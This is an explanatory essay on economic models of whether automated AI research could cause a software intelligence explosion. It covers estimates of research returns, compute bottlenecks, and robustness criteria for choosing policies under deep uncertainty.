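Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the explosion and the fizzle with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

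The general version comes from the economics of innovation, where Charles Jones proposed it in 1995. Let S be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research scales with effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice the effort to improve at the same percentage rate.

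While people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on S. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to S. Putting S in place of E gives:

growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves, while a smaller λ makes growth slow down. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r, so the threshold is r = 1. r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

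The same exponent determines how long each doubling takes, which is 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The next table applies this to an invented example in which λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in months | Software after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 | About 64 times better |
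| 1 | 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6 | 8 times better |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 times | 6, 12 | 4 times better |

On this measure, all three futures are the same for the first six months. In the first row, the doublings then get so short that the equation gives infinitely good software after about 20 and a half months. That is impossible, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. A model therefore needs a ceiling on S, and its height is another uncertainty because nobody knows how far away those limits are.

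Progress can be fast even in a fizzle. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

The speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.4 and each doubling 76 percent as long as the last. With the same r but λ at 1, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace after about a year and a half. An analyst who fixes λ at 1 and varies only r leaves out part of the spread in possible speeds.

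### How large r might be

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most estimates are a little above 1, with ranges that extend well below it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Chess, linear programming, game-playing AI and logic solvers | 0.8 to 3.5 | Not given |
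| Chan and colleagues, using Epoch AI's figures | Three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The third row comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. The result for language models was the highest, and the only one whose range lay wholly above 1. But paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For example, designers of language models borrowed an important technique, the residual connection, from research on images, and a count of language papers misses the effort that went into it.

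Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Research inputs grew at a combined rate of about 1.15 a year (in natural logarithms, where 0.69 is one doubling) and software efficiency at about 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.96, which is on the opposite side of the dividing line from the first method's estimate.

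The disputed figure for software efficiency can by itself determine whether the result is a fizzle or an explosion. A rate of 1.1 means that the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in inputs, a gain of 1.5 times would make r about 0.35, a clear fizzle, and 10 times would make it 2, a clear explosion.

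Tadepalli reached the same conclusion with a more formal method. In a simulation that drew each input at random from its likely range, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning everything else would remove 24 percent. The ability to take on new tasks looked less likely to hold progress back. Its central return was 3.45, although its range (0.60 to 8.22) also extended below 1.

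All of these figures come from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make r look too high, because some software improvements help only in very large models. Other omissions would make r look too low; most estimates, for example, leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The estimates also come from overlapping teams. Davidson and Eth are among Chan's co-authors, and Parker Whitfill contributed to several of the papers in this field. The estimates' agreement that r is near 1 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

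A central estimate of r this close to 1 is frustrating for a forecaster. Exploratory analysts can run the model with r both above and below 1, since nobody knows which is correct and any plan that depends on the answer is relying on a guess.

### When computing power runs short

The growth equation treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers who share one data centre may spend most of their time waiting for results.

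To represent this, economists use a formula with two inputs. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the labour of AI researchers, and give them equal weight (an invented choice):

research input = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, perhaps through better choice of experiments.

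Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that research input is also 1, and then only L grows. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. As L grows very large, L^ρ approaches 0 and research input approaches (½)^(−1) = 2. If the elasticity is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is (½)^(−4) = 16.

| Elasticity of substitution | Input with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
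| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Adding this formula to the invented example changes its most dramatic row, where r is 2. Without a bottleneck, software was about 64 times better after 18 months. It is now 4.9 times better with an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.5 times better with 0.8. These results are close because AI labour has not yet grown enough to approach either limit, and most of the slowdown so far comes from the weight of one half on chips. After five years, software is about 36 times better with an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times better with 0.8. An analyst interested in the first two years should therefore pay as much attention to the weight as to the elasticity.

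*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies can easily replace labour with chips, they should have bought far more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

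They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments need more computing power as models grow, so they measured chips by how many experiments close to the size of the company's largest models the chips could run. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, more AI labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

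There is too little data to tell which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The estimates also depend on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Better software does not remove the bottleneck in the second version, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the models they have to match by the same proportion. To get past the bottleneck, AI researchers would need to learn more from small experiments.

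When the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth can keep speeding up only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. When the elasticity is exactly 1, growth keeps speeding up only if r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts their estimates of r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and labour depend on each other.

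Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't account for this problem, because the model includes the chips that run AI researchers but no separate computing power for experiments. The figure is therefore best read as the result if experiments don't become a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they achieve, which would provide more direct evidence than another study of past spending.

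### Putting a forecasting model to another use

Most existing models of self-improvement are forecasting models. Tadepalli places the AI Futures Project's model in the Jones family, along with Forethought's and a 2025 model by Davidson and Tom Houlden. All of them treat AI research as a single stock of effort, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's example is that, in a Jones-style model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

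A group led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a simpler calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They multiply three numbers: how much software improves with more research, how much research improves with more capable AI, and how much AI's capability improves with better software. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips. Unlike the standard test of r, this one doesn't require full automation, so researchers can apply it to AI companies now.

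They measure capability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They estimate that the product passes 1 when each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The gain per point has been around 9 percent since coding agents launched, though it has been rising. The estimate is rough and relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

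An analyst can use a forecasting model for exploration by keeping its equations and replacing each probability distribution with a range. A forecaster reports the share of runs that end in an explosion, while an exploratory analyst looks for what separates those runs from the rest. In Tadepalli's study, for example, none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. This comparison is useful even to someone who rejects the study's overall figure of 49 percent.

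The analyst also has to add policies, since a forecast usually has none. Most proposals for slowing AI research would change a particular term. Capping the share of computing power that companies may use for research reduces K and E. Export controls reduce K in China. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule makes E depend on the value of S nine months earlier.

The calculation below adds that rule to the invented example. It leaves out the compute bottleneck and holds research effort at its starting level for the first nine months, until the first improved model is old enough to use.

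| r | Software after 18 months, no rule | With the nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 64 times better | 4.4 times better |
| 1 | 8 times better | 3.6 times better |
| 0.5 | 4 times better | 2.9 times better |

The rule removes more than nine-tenths of the improvement in the explosion and about a quarter in the fizzle. This supports the project's argument for the rule, but that argument can obscure the drawback in the fizzle, where losing a quarter of the improvement may be a serious loss for people who were never in danger. How to weigh these results depends on the losses attached to each future.

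### Choosing ranges and sampling them

Analysts usually begin with the published estimates and widen them until critics of those estimates can recognize their own views. For self-improvement, the evidence so far supports ranges like these:

| Quantity | Possible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.3 to 3.5 | Lowest and highest values in the studies above |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0 to 2.6 | Whitfill and Wu's two estimates |
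| Yearly gain in software efficiency before automation | 1.5 to 10 times | Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected |
| First doubling after full automation | 1 to 6 months | Forethought's guess of a month or two, up to the invented example |
| Time to train a new model | A few days to 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues for the upper figure; the lower one is invented |

Some of these quantities are related. Researchers calculate r from past gains in efficiency, so a future with very slow past gains and a very high r needs an explanation, such as unusually slow growth in research effort. If analysts vary the two independently, many of their futures will make no sense. It is better to vary the measurements and calculate r from them.

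Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Six quantities with ten values each make a million futures, and testing five policies in each future with four models would take 20 million runs. Purely random sampling needs fewer runs but can leave gaps and clusters.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common compromise. To choose 1,000 futures, the computer divides the range of each quantity into 1,000 equal slices and picks one value from every slice. It then shuffles each quantity's values and builds the first future from the first value of every quantity, the second future from the second, and so on. The futures cover each quantity's whole range evenly, however many quantities there are. Analysts run every policy in the same 1,000 futures, so any difference in results comes from the policies.

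A sample can cover each quantity evenly and still miss some combinations. If six quantities can each be low, medium or high, there are 729 combinations, so 1,000 futures provide an average of fewer than one and a half for each. A policy that fails only in a few combinations could easily pass. Testing only the extreme values would not solve this because, as Bankes warned, a small change in the middle of a range can make some models jump from one kind of result to another. Analysts often take more samples where the results change quickly, which in these models is where r or an elasticity is close to 1.

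### What the models leave out

The most obvious omission from the standard equation is intelligence. The equation treats better software as more researchers, so the model has to convert a smarter researcher into some number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Nobody has good data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart does the work of two ordinary researchers or two thousand.

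The equation also lets software improve continuously, but companies train new models in runs that can last three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models development as separate cycles, and once research is fast enough, the length of a cycle limits the speed of improvement. Companies might avoid the wait by improving a model after training. If they can't, the one-month doublings in the invented example could not happen.

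The same paper finds that sharing results can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single company's research would be. A model of one company cannot capture this effect. The finding suggests that Plan A, by requiring companies to publish their methods, could strengthen the feedback while making it easier to supervise.

Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration may be a temporary "growth spurt". AI might rapidly improve the parts of the process that are easy to measure and then have little left to gain. If a piece of software already uses chips at 50 percent of their potential, research can at most double its efficiency. AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at medicine or business. However, they also describe a loop through the economy that could prolong progress, where better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips.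 Models with a fixed stock of chips leave out this loop and will understate how long progress can continue.

People's reactions are harder to put into an equation. Forethought suggests that people might respond to AI progress as governments responded to COVID-19, imposing restrictions as cases rose and lifting them as cases fell. If people slowed AI research when progress seemed too fast and loosened the limits when it seemed too slow, growth could stay roughly steady whatever the value of r. An exploratory model can include this reaction as one of its assumptions, with a delay before people act.

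These growth models calculate how fast AI progresses, but not whether people keep control of it, who gains power or how many people lose their jobs. To connect that speed to the goals in a government's frame, analysts need further assumptions about how much harder oversight becomes when progress is faster, and there is even less data to support those assumptions than there is for r.

### Do the ranges bring probabilities back in?

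Exploratory modelling is meant to work without agreed probabilities, but critics can reply that choosing a range implies probabilities. An analyst who varies r between 0.5 and 2 in effect gives every value outside that range a probability of zero. Spreading the runs evenly inside the range looks like a claim that all the values in it are equally likely.

A small calculation strengthens the objection. With λ fixed at 1, r between 0.5 and 2 is the same as β between 2 and 0.5. Growth speeds up in 67 percent of runs if the analyst spreads them evenly over r, but in only 33 percent if the analyst spreads them evenly over β. Both samples cover the same futures, and neither choice is more neutral. The percentage depends on how someone wrote the equation, so it can't be read as the chance of an explosion.

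The calculation also shows which results don't depend on the choice of sample. In both samples, the type of growth changes at r = 1, and any other sample with enough runs would show the same change. The point where a policy starts to fail depends on the model, not on how many runs fall on each side of it. Analysts can therefore report that point and treat the percentages as a rough record of the search.

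This answers the complaint about even spacing better than the complaint about the edges. Leaving out r = 10 is still a judgement about likelihood, though a weaker one than a full probability distribution. People who would never agree on the odds of r = 2 may agree that it is possible. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* makes a related case against methods that need a complete set of probabilities to start. With a range, analysts can put off arguing about likelihood until they know which values affect the decision.

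Analysts can also widen a parameter's range until the conclusion changes. If a policy fails only when r is above 5, readers who consider such values absurd can disregard the failure. Anyone who takes it seriously would have to explain why every published estimate of r is too low.

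## Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

After analysts have used a model to test every policy in every future, there is often no obvious winner. One policy may do well in most futures and terribly in a few, while another is mediocre in all of them. Analysts can compare such policies without agreed probabilities by using a measure of robustness, but there are several, and the choice of measure can change which policy ranks highest.

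A table small enough to check by hand shows how they come apart. All of its numbers are invented.

| Policy | Loss if self-improvement fizzles | Loss if progress is steady | Loss in an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Slow now | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Prepare, and pace on a trigger | 10 | 15 | 45 |

The returns to software research are below 1 in the fizzle, about 1 in the steady future and above 1 in the explosion. Each loss in the table combines all the harms a government might want to avoid, from accidents to delayed medical treatments, so people who weigh those harms differently would enter different losses.

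Proceeding causes no loss in the fizzle, because people get the benefits of AI at full speed and the danger never arrives. Slowing now causes a loss of 40 there because the delay protects nobody. Under the trigger plan, the government prepares the tools for pacing but uses them only if a monitored quantity passes a set value. Preparation causes a small loss in the fizzle. In the explosion, the plan does slightly worse than slowing now because the slowdown starts later. Its loss there is 45 if the response takes effect in time, and would be larger if the response came late.

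### Four measures

In the formulas below, a is a policy and f is a future.

**Worst case.** The score is the largest loss the policy suffers anywhere:

worst loss(a) = max over f of loss(a, f)

The maximin rule, named for maximizing the minimum performance, chooses the policy with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 90 for proceeding, 40 for slowing now and 45 for the trigger plan, so the rule chooses slowing now. It needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. But it ignores how each policy performs outside its worst future. Slowing now does 5 points better than the trigger plan in the explosion, but 30 points worse in the fizzle and 15 points worse in the steady future. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of climate economics, Cai (2025) considers worst-case policies often too conservative and regret-based policies less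 so.

**Minimax regret.** Regret compares a policy with the best one available in the same future:

regret(a, f) = loss(a, f) − the smallest loss of any policy in f

The policy with the smallest maximum regret ranks first. In the invented table, the smallest loss is 0 in the fizzle future, 15 in the steady future and 40 in the explosion future.

| Policy | Regret in the fizzle | Regret in the steady future | Regret in the explosion | Maximum |
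|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Slow now | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Trigger plan | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The trigger plan is best only in the steady future, but it is never far behind the best policy in the others. To compare policies by regret, analysts have to assume that a point of loss matters equally in every future. They also need a good list of policies, because a policy's regret depends on the alternatives it is compared with.

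**Satisficing.** The economist Herbert Simon used this word for choosing an option that is good enough. Analysts set a highest acceptable loss, T, and count the futures in which the policy stays within it:

share(a) = number of futures with loss(a, f) ≤ T, divided by the number of futures

When there are several goals, a policy passes in a future only if it meets the minimum level for each one. The measure does not reflect how badly a policy fails, and the result can depend heavily on T.

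| Highest acceptable loss | Proceed | Slow now | Trigger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 30 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 45 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

**Expected loss.** This is the standard measure when people do agree on the probabilities:

expected loss(a) = sum over f of probability(f) × loss(a, f)

If the three futures are equally likely, the expected loss is 36.7 for proceeding, 36.7 for slowing now and 23.3 for the trigger plan. Ranking the policies by average regret gives the same order, because each policy's average regret is its expected loss minus the same amount (18.3 here). The difference between minimax regret and expected loss therefore comes from using the maximum regret instead of the average.

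### How often the measures agree

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, tested ten measures on three water problems. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The others were the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 policies, 28 futures) and flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river (11 plans, 3,000 futures). For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures put the pair in the same order. These are three of their comparisons:

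| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average with equal odds | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and average with equal odds | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

In Adelaide, the worst-case measure agreed with the other two measures less than half the time. Many of the plans had a reliability of zero in the worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand in every year. These plans therefore tied on the worst-case measure, even though some did much better than others in other futures.

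Minimax regret and the equal-odds average, by contrast, ranked at least 89 percent of pairs of plans the same way in every case. A planner who used minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities would usually have ranked the plans much like one who treated all the futures as equally likely. The comparison didn't include satisficing, so it doesn't show whether counting the futures in which each plan performs acceptably would have given similar results.

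Measures rank policies the same way more often when they use similar calculations and when the same policies do well in most futures. If one policy beats another in every future, none of the four measures above can rank it lower.

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure to suit the decision. Satisficing makes sense when there is a hard limit, such as a city running out of water, and regret makes sense when planners also worry about paying for expensive infrastructure that turns out to be unneeded. The more severe the consequences of failure, the more weight the worst futures should get. Automated AI research raises these concerns because a loss of control would be a hard limit and an unnecessary slowdown would be like building unneeded infrastructure. A government could reasonably use one measure for catastrophe and another for delay.

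Planners who worry that one extreme future will decide the comparison can use the 90th percentile of regret, the level that a policy's regret exceeds in only a tenth of futures. In the water problems, this measure agreed with ordinary minimax regret on 96 to 98 percent of pairs of policies.

### Break-even odds

Analysts can also use expected loss without agreeing on the probabilities. They leave the disputed probability blank and work out which values would change the decision. Let p be the chance of an explosion in the invented table, and split the remaining probability equally between the fizzle and the steady future. The expected losses are then:

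- Proceed: 10(1 − p) + 90p = 10 + 80p
- Slow now: 35(1 − p) + 40p = 35 + 5p
- Trigger plan: 12.5(1 − p) + 45p = 12.5 + 32.5p

The 10 in the first line is the average of the two losses from proceeding when there is no explosion, 0 and 20. The trigger plan beats proceeding when 12.5 + 32.5p is less than 10 + 80p, which is true when p is above 2.5/47.5, or about 5 percent. It beats slowing now when p is below 22.5/27.5, or about 82 percent.

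| Chance of an explosion | Proceed | Slow now | Trigger plan | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6 | 35.1 | 13.2 | Proceed |
| 10% | 18.0 | 35.5 | 15.8 | Trigger plan |
| 70% | 66.0 | 38.5 | 35.3 | Trigger plan |
| 90% | 82.0 | 39.5 | 41.8 | Slow now |

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an explosion at 10 percent and a worried colleague puts it at 70 percent. If they can only proceed or slow now, the break-even chance is one in three, which lies between their estimates, so they have to argue about the odds. Once the trigger plan is an option, both prefer it, and neither has to change their forecast. People with estimates of 2 percent or 90 percent would still prefer a different policy, but for them the trigger plan scores less than 3 points below their first choice.

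The equal split between fizzle and steady progress is an assumption. If all the remaining probability goes to the fizzle, the trigger plan beats proceeding only if the chance of explosion is above 18 percent. If it all goes to steady progress, the trigger plan beats slowing now only if the chance of explosion is below 75 percent. Between those two values, the trigger plan has the lowest expected loss however people divide the rest.

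People may also dispute the losses. With the equal split restored, if the loss from preparing in the fizzle were 30 instead of 10, the trigger plan would be best only when the chance of an explosion was between about 22 and 71 percent. The sceptic at 10 percent would then want to proceed. The two colleagues would still disagree, but about the loss from preparing, which is easier to investigate than the chance of an explosion.

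*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes a climate policy study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They modelled 1,611 futures, then mapped which policy did better depending on how likely climate change was to cause high damage and how likely the economy was to depart from standard assumptions, for instance because people learn about a new technology from those who adopt it. The combination did better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers could find their own probabilities on the map and see which policy did better there.

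### The dispute over "good enough"

Break-even odds can't settle the choice of policy when some people's estimates are above them and others' are below. Advocates of Robust Decision Making usually then recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend it as a standard of rational choice. They think people who try to maximize utility under such uncertainty may be deceiving themselves.

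In Mogensen and Thorstad's reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that the evidence on a deeply uncertain question fits many different probabilities. Even John Broome, a philosopher who wants climate policy to maximize expected value, accepts this. The second premise is that a policy can be best under someone's best-guess probability and disastrous under others that the evidence allows. In the invented table, for example, proceeding is best at 2 percent and by far the worst at 70 percent. The conclusion is that optimizing for the best guess alone is unwise.

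Broome rejects the conclusion. He advises planners to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and to estimate the probabilities as well as possible. An argument from the statistician Leonard Savage supports this. Someone unsure which probability is right can average the candidates, so someone who finds the sceptic and the worried colleague equally credible should act on a 40 percent chance. A careful best guess would then already allow for the possibility of being wrong.

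Some philosophers reply that a rational person need not have a single best guess. James Joyce argues that when evidence is incomplete, opinions should be incomplete too. On this view, averaging 10 and 70 percent produces a precise number that the evidence does not support.

But robust satisficing may also rely on hidden probabilities. An analyst who prefers a policy that passes in 80 percent of futures to one that passes in 70 percent has to give each future some weight. Counting the futures equally is mathematically the same as giving them equal probabilities and valuing every pass at 1 and every failure at 0. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who proposed an early robustness measure in 1972, pointed out this equivalence themselves. The weights matter in practice. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) found that the choice of scenarios strongly affects the robustness values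 analysts calculate for a standard test case called the Lake Problem. The share of accelerating runs in the growth model was similarly sensitive to how the equation was written.

Mogensen and Thorstad partly answer the objection by counting probability distributions instead of futures. A policy then scores well if its expected result is acceptable under most of the distributions that fit the evidence. Weights on futures behave like probabilities because exactly one future will happen. But if Joyce is right, none of the distributions has to be the true one, so weights on them need not be probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Advocates of the methods often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests they believe in a true distribution. And most applications count futures, where Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer.

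A separate complaint is that satisficing settles for enough when more is available. A government might choose a climate policy that meets its targets in most futures over one that cuts both emissions and costs further in every future. Simon's work doesn't justify this, because he recommended satisficing to people who are still searching and need time to find each further option. The simplest repair is to require an acceptable score, remove any policy that another one beats in every future, and then choose among the rest on other grounds.

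Mogensen and Thorstad's own defence of satisficing comes from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. If voters can name only their favourite policy, similar policies split the vote. Suppose 60 percent favour a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent favour the tax alone. If someone adds a second version of the subsidy and the majority splits equally between the two versions, the tax alone wins with 40 percent to 30 percent for each version. If voters can instead approve of every policy they find acceptable, most of those who like one version will also approve of the other, and a policy with a subsidy wins.

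This defence counts against measures based on regret, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often call a policy acceptable in a future when its regret there is small, so their results can change with the list, as can those of minimax regret. Suppose someone adds an immediate halt to all AI research to the invented table, with losses of 60 in the fizzle, 60 in the steady future and 0 in the explosion. The halt has a maximum regret of 60, so minimax regret would not select it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the explosion from 40 to 0, which raises the trigger plan's maximum regret from 10 to 45. Slowing now stays at 40 and becomes the recommended policy. A lobbyist could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a policy that has no chance of adoption. A fixed limit on losses avoids this, because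 whether a policy passes doesn't depend on the alternatives.

They concede that the voting argument is incomplete. Letting voters approve several options may be better than making them name one, but other voting systems might be better still, and some don't require a threshold for what is acceptable.

Thorstad's later *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* treats Robust Decision Making as a heuristic for institutions, meaning a practical procedure for reaching good decisions, rather than as a standard of right choice, which defines what makes a decision correct. London's planners, for example, had to decide how high to build the Thames flood wall so that it would last until 2100, but climate models couldn't give reliable local forecasts that far ahead. Robust Decision Making suits such institutions because they have the resources for long analysis, make decisions as a group and have to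 explain those decisions to the public.

This can be reconciled with Broome's view, since someone can believe that the right policy maximizes expected value and still think that a government will find it more often by stress-testing its plans. But that claim needs evidence, and as Mogensen and Thorstad noted in 2020, the methods are too new to have a track record on decisions whose results take decades to appear.

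### A small chance of catastrophe

Counting the futures in which a policy meets its goals is most misleading when a rare failure is irreversible. Suppose two policies are each tested in 1,000 futures. Policy A meets its goals in 990, but in the other 10 futures people permanently lose control of AI. Policy B meets its goals in 900, and in the other 100 futures the benefits of AI arrive a year later than the government promised. Policy A scores higher, at 99 percent to 90 percent, but few people would choose it.

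Analysts can set a separate limit on catastrophe and require a policy to stay within it in every future, whatever its score on other goals. This would rule out A. But a wide enough search will probably find a future in which every policy ends in catastrophe. All the policies would then fail, and the test couldn't distinguish between them, as happened with the worst-case criterion in Adelaide. Analysts could instead count the futures that end in catastrophe under each policy, but they would then have to decide again how to weight the futures.

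A policy can have low maximum regret and still end in disaster, because if every policy leads to catastrophe in some future, none of them has any regret there. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the planet uninhabitable. People would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. This is another reason Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold when the aim is to avoid global catastrophe.

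Counting probability distributions works better here than counting futures. The expected loss under each distribution reflects both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, so a policy like A would have an unacceptable expected loss under any distribution that gave its 10 disasters a noticeable chance. But calculating expected loss still requires a number for the size of the loss, and for human extinction or permanent loss of control, people may disagree about that number by a factor of thousands.

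Break-even odds at least make the consequences of such a number clear. If proceeding into an explosion costs 1,000 instead of 90, the trigger plan beats proceeding whenever the chance of an explosion is above about 0.3 percent, down from 5 percent. Proceeding still passes in two futures out of three at any limit from 20 to 89. To defend proceeding on expected loss, its supporters would need to be confident that the chance of an explosion is below about 0.3 percent, or show that the loss is much smaller than 1,000. Published estimates of the returns to software research give little support for such confidence.

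### Robust does not mean moderate

Whether a robust policy is a compromise depends on the losses. In the invented table, the trigger plan does best, and it is the middle option. If slowing now led to losses of only 8 in the fizzle and 20 in the steady future, its maximum regret would be 8 and it would beat the trigger plan. If proceeding led to a loss of 45 instead of 90 in an explosion, it would do best, with a maximum regret of 5.

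In a July 2026 climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 models by combining published components: five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested each path in all 100 models to find the one with the smallest maximum regret. That path was well away from the middle of the 100.

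The winning path reaches zero net emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the candidates get there later, and 30 percent not until after 2100. Peak warming on the winning path averages 2.2°C. It stays at or below 2.6°C in all 100 models, after averaging over the uncertain numbers within each one. Across all the paths, peak warming reaches as much as 5°C.

Fast cuts perform best because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the right amount by about 500 billion tonnes causes, on average, four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, so losses accumulate year after year.

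Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best path if all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the robust path, a difference they attribute to aversion to regret. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the candidate with the lowest average regret reached zero in 2050, as did the one with the lowest maximum regret. Average regret and average performance should favour the same path when the candidates and weights are the same, just as they rank the policies in the invented table identically. The equal-odds path was not one of the 100 candidates, so part of the gap may come from limiting the robust choice to those candidates.

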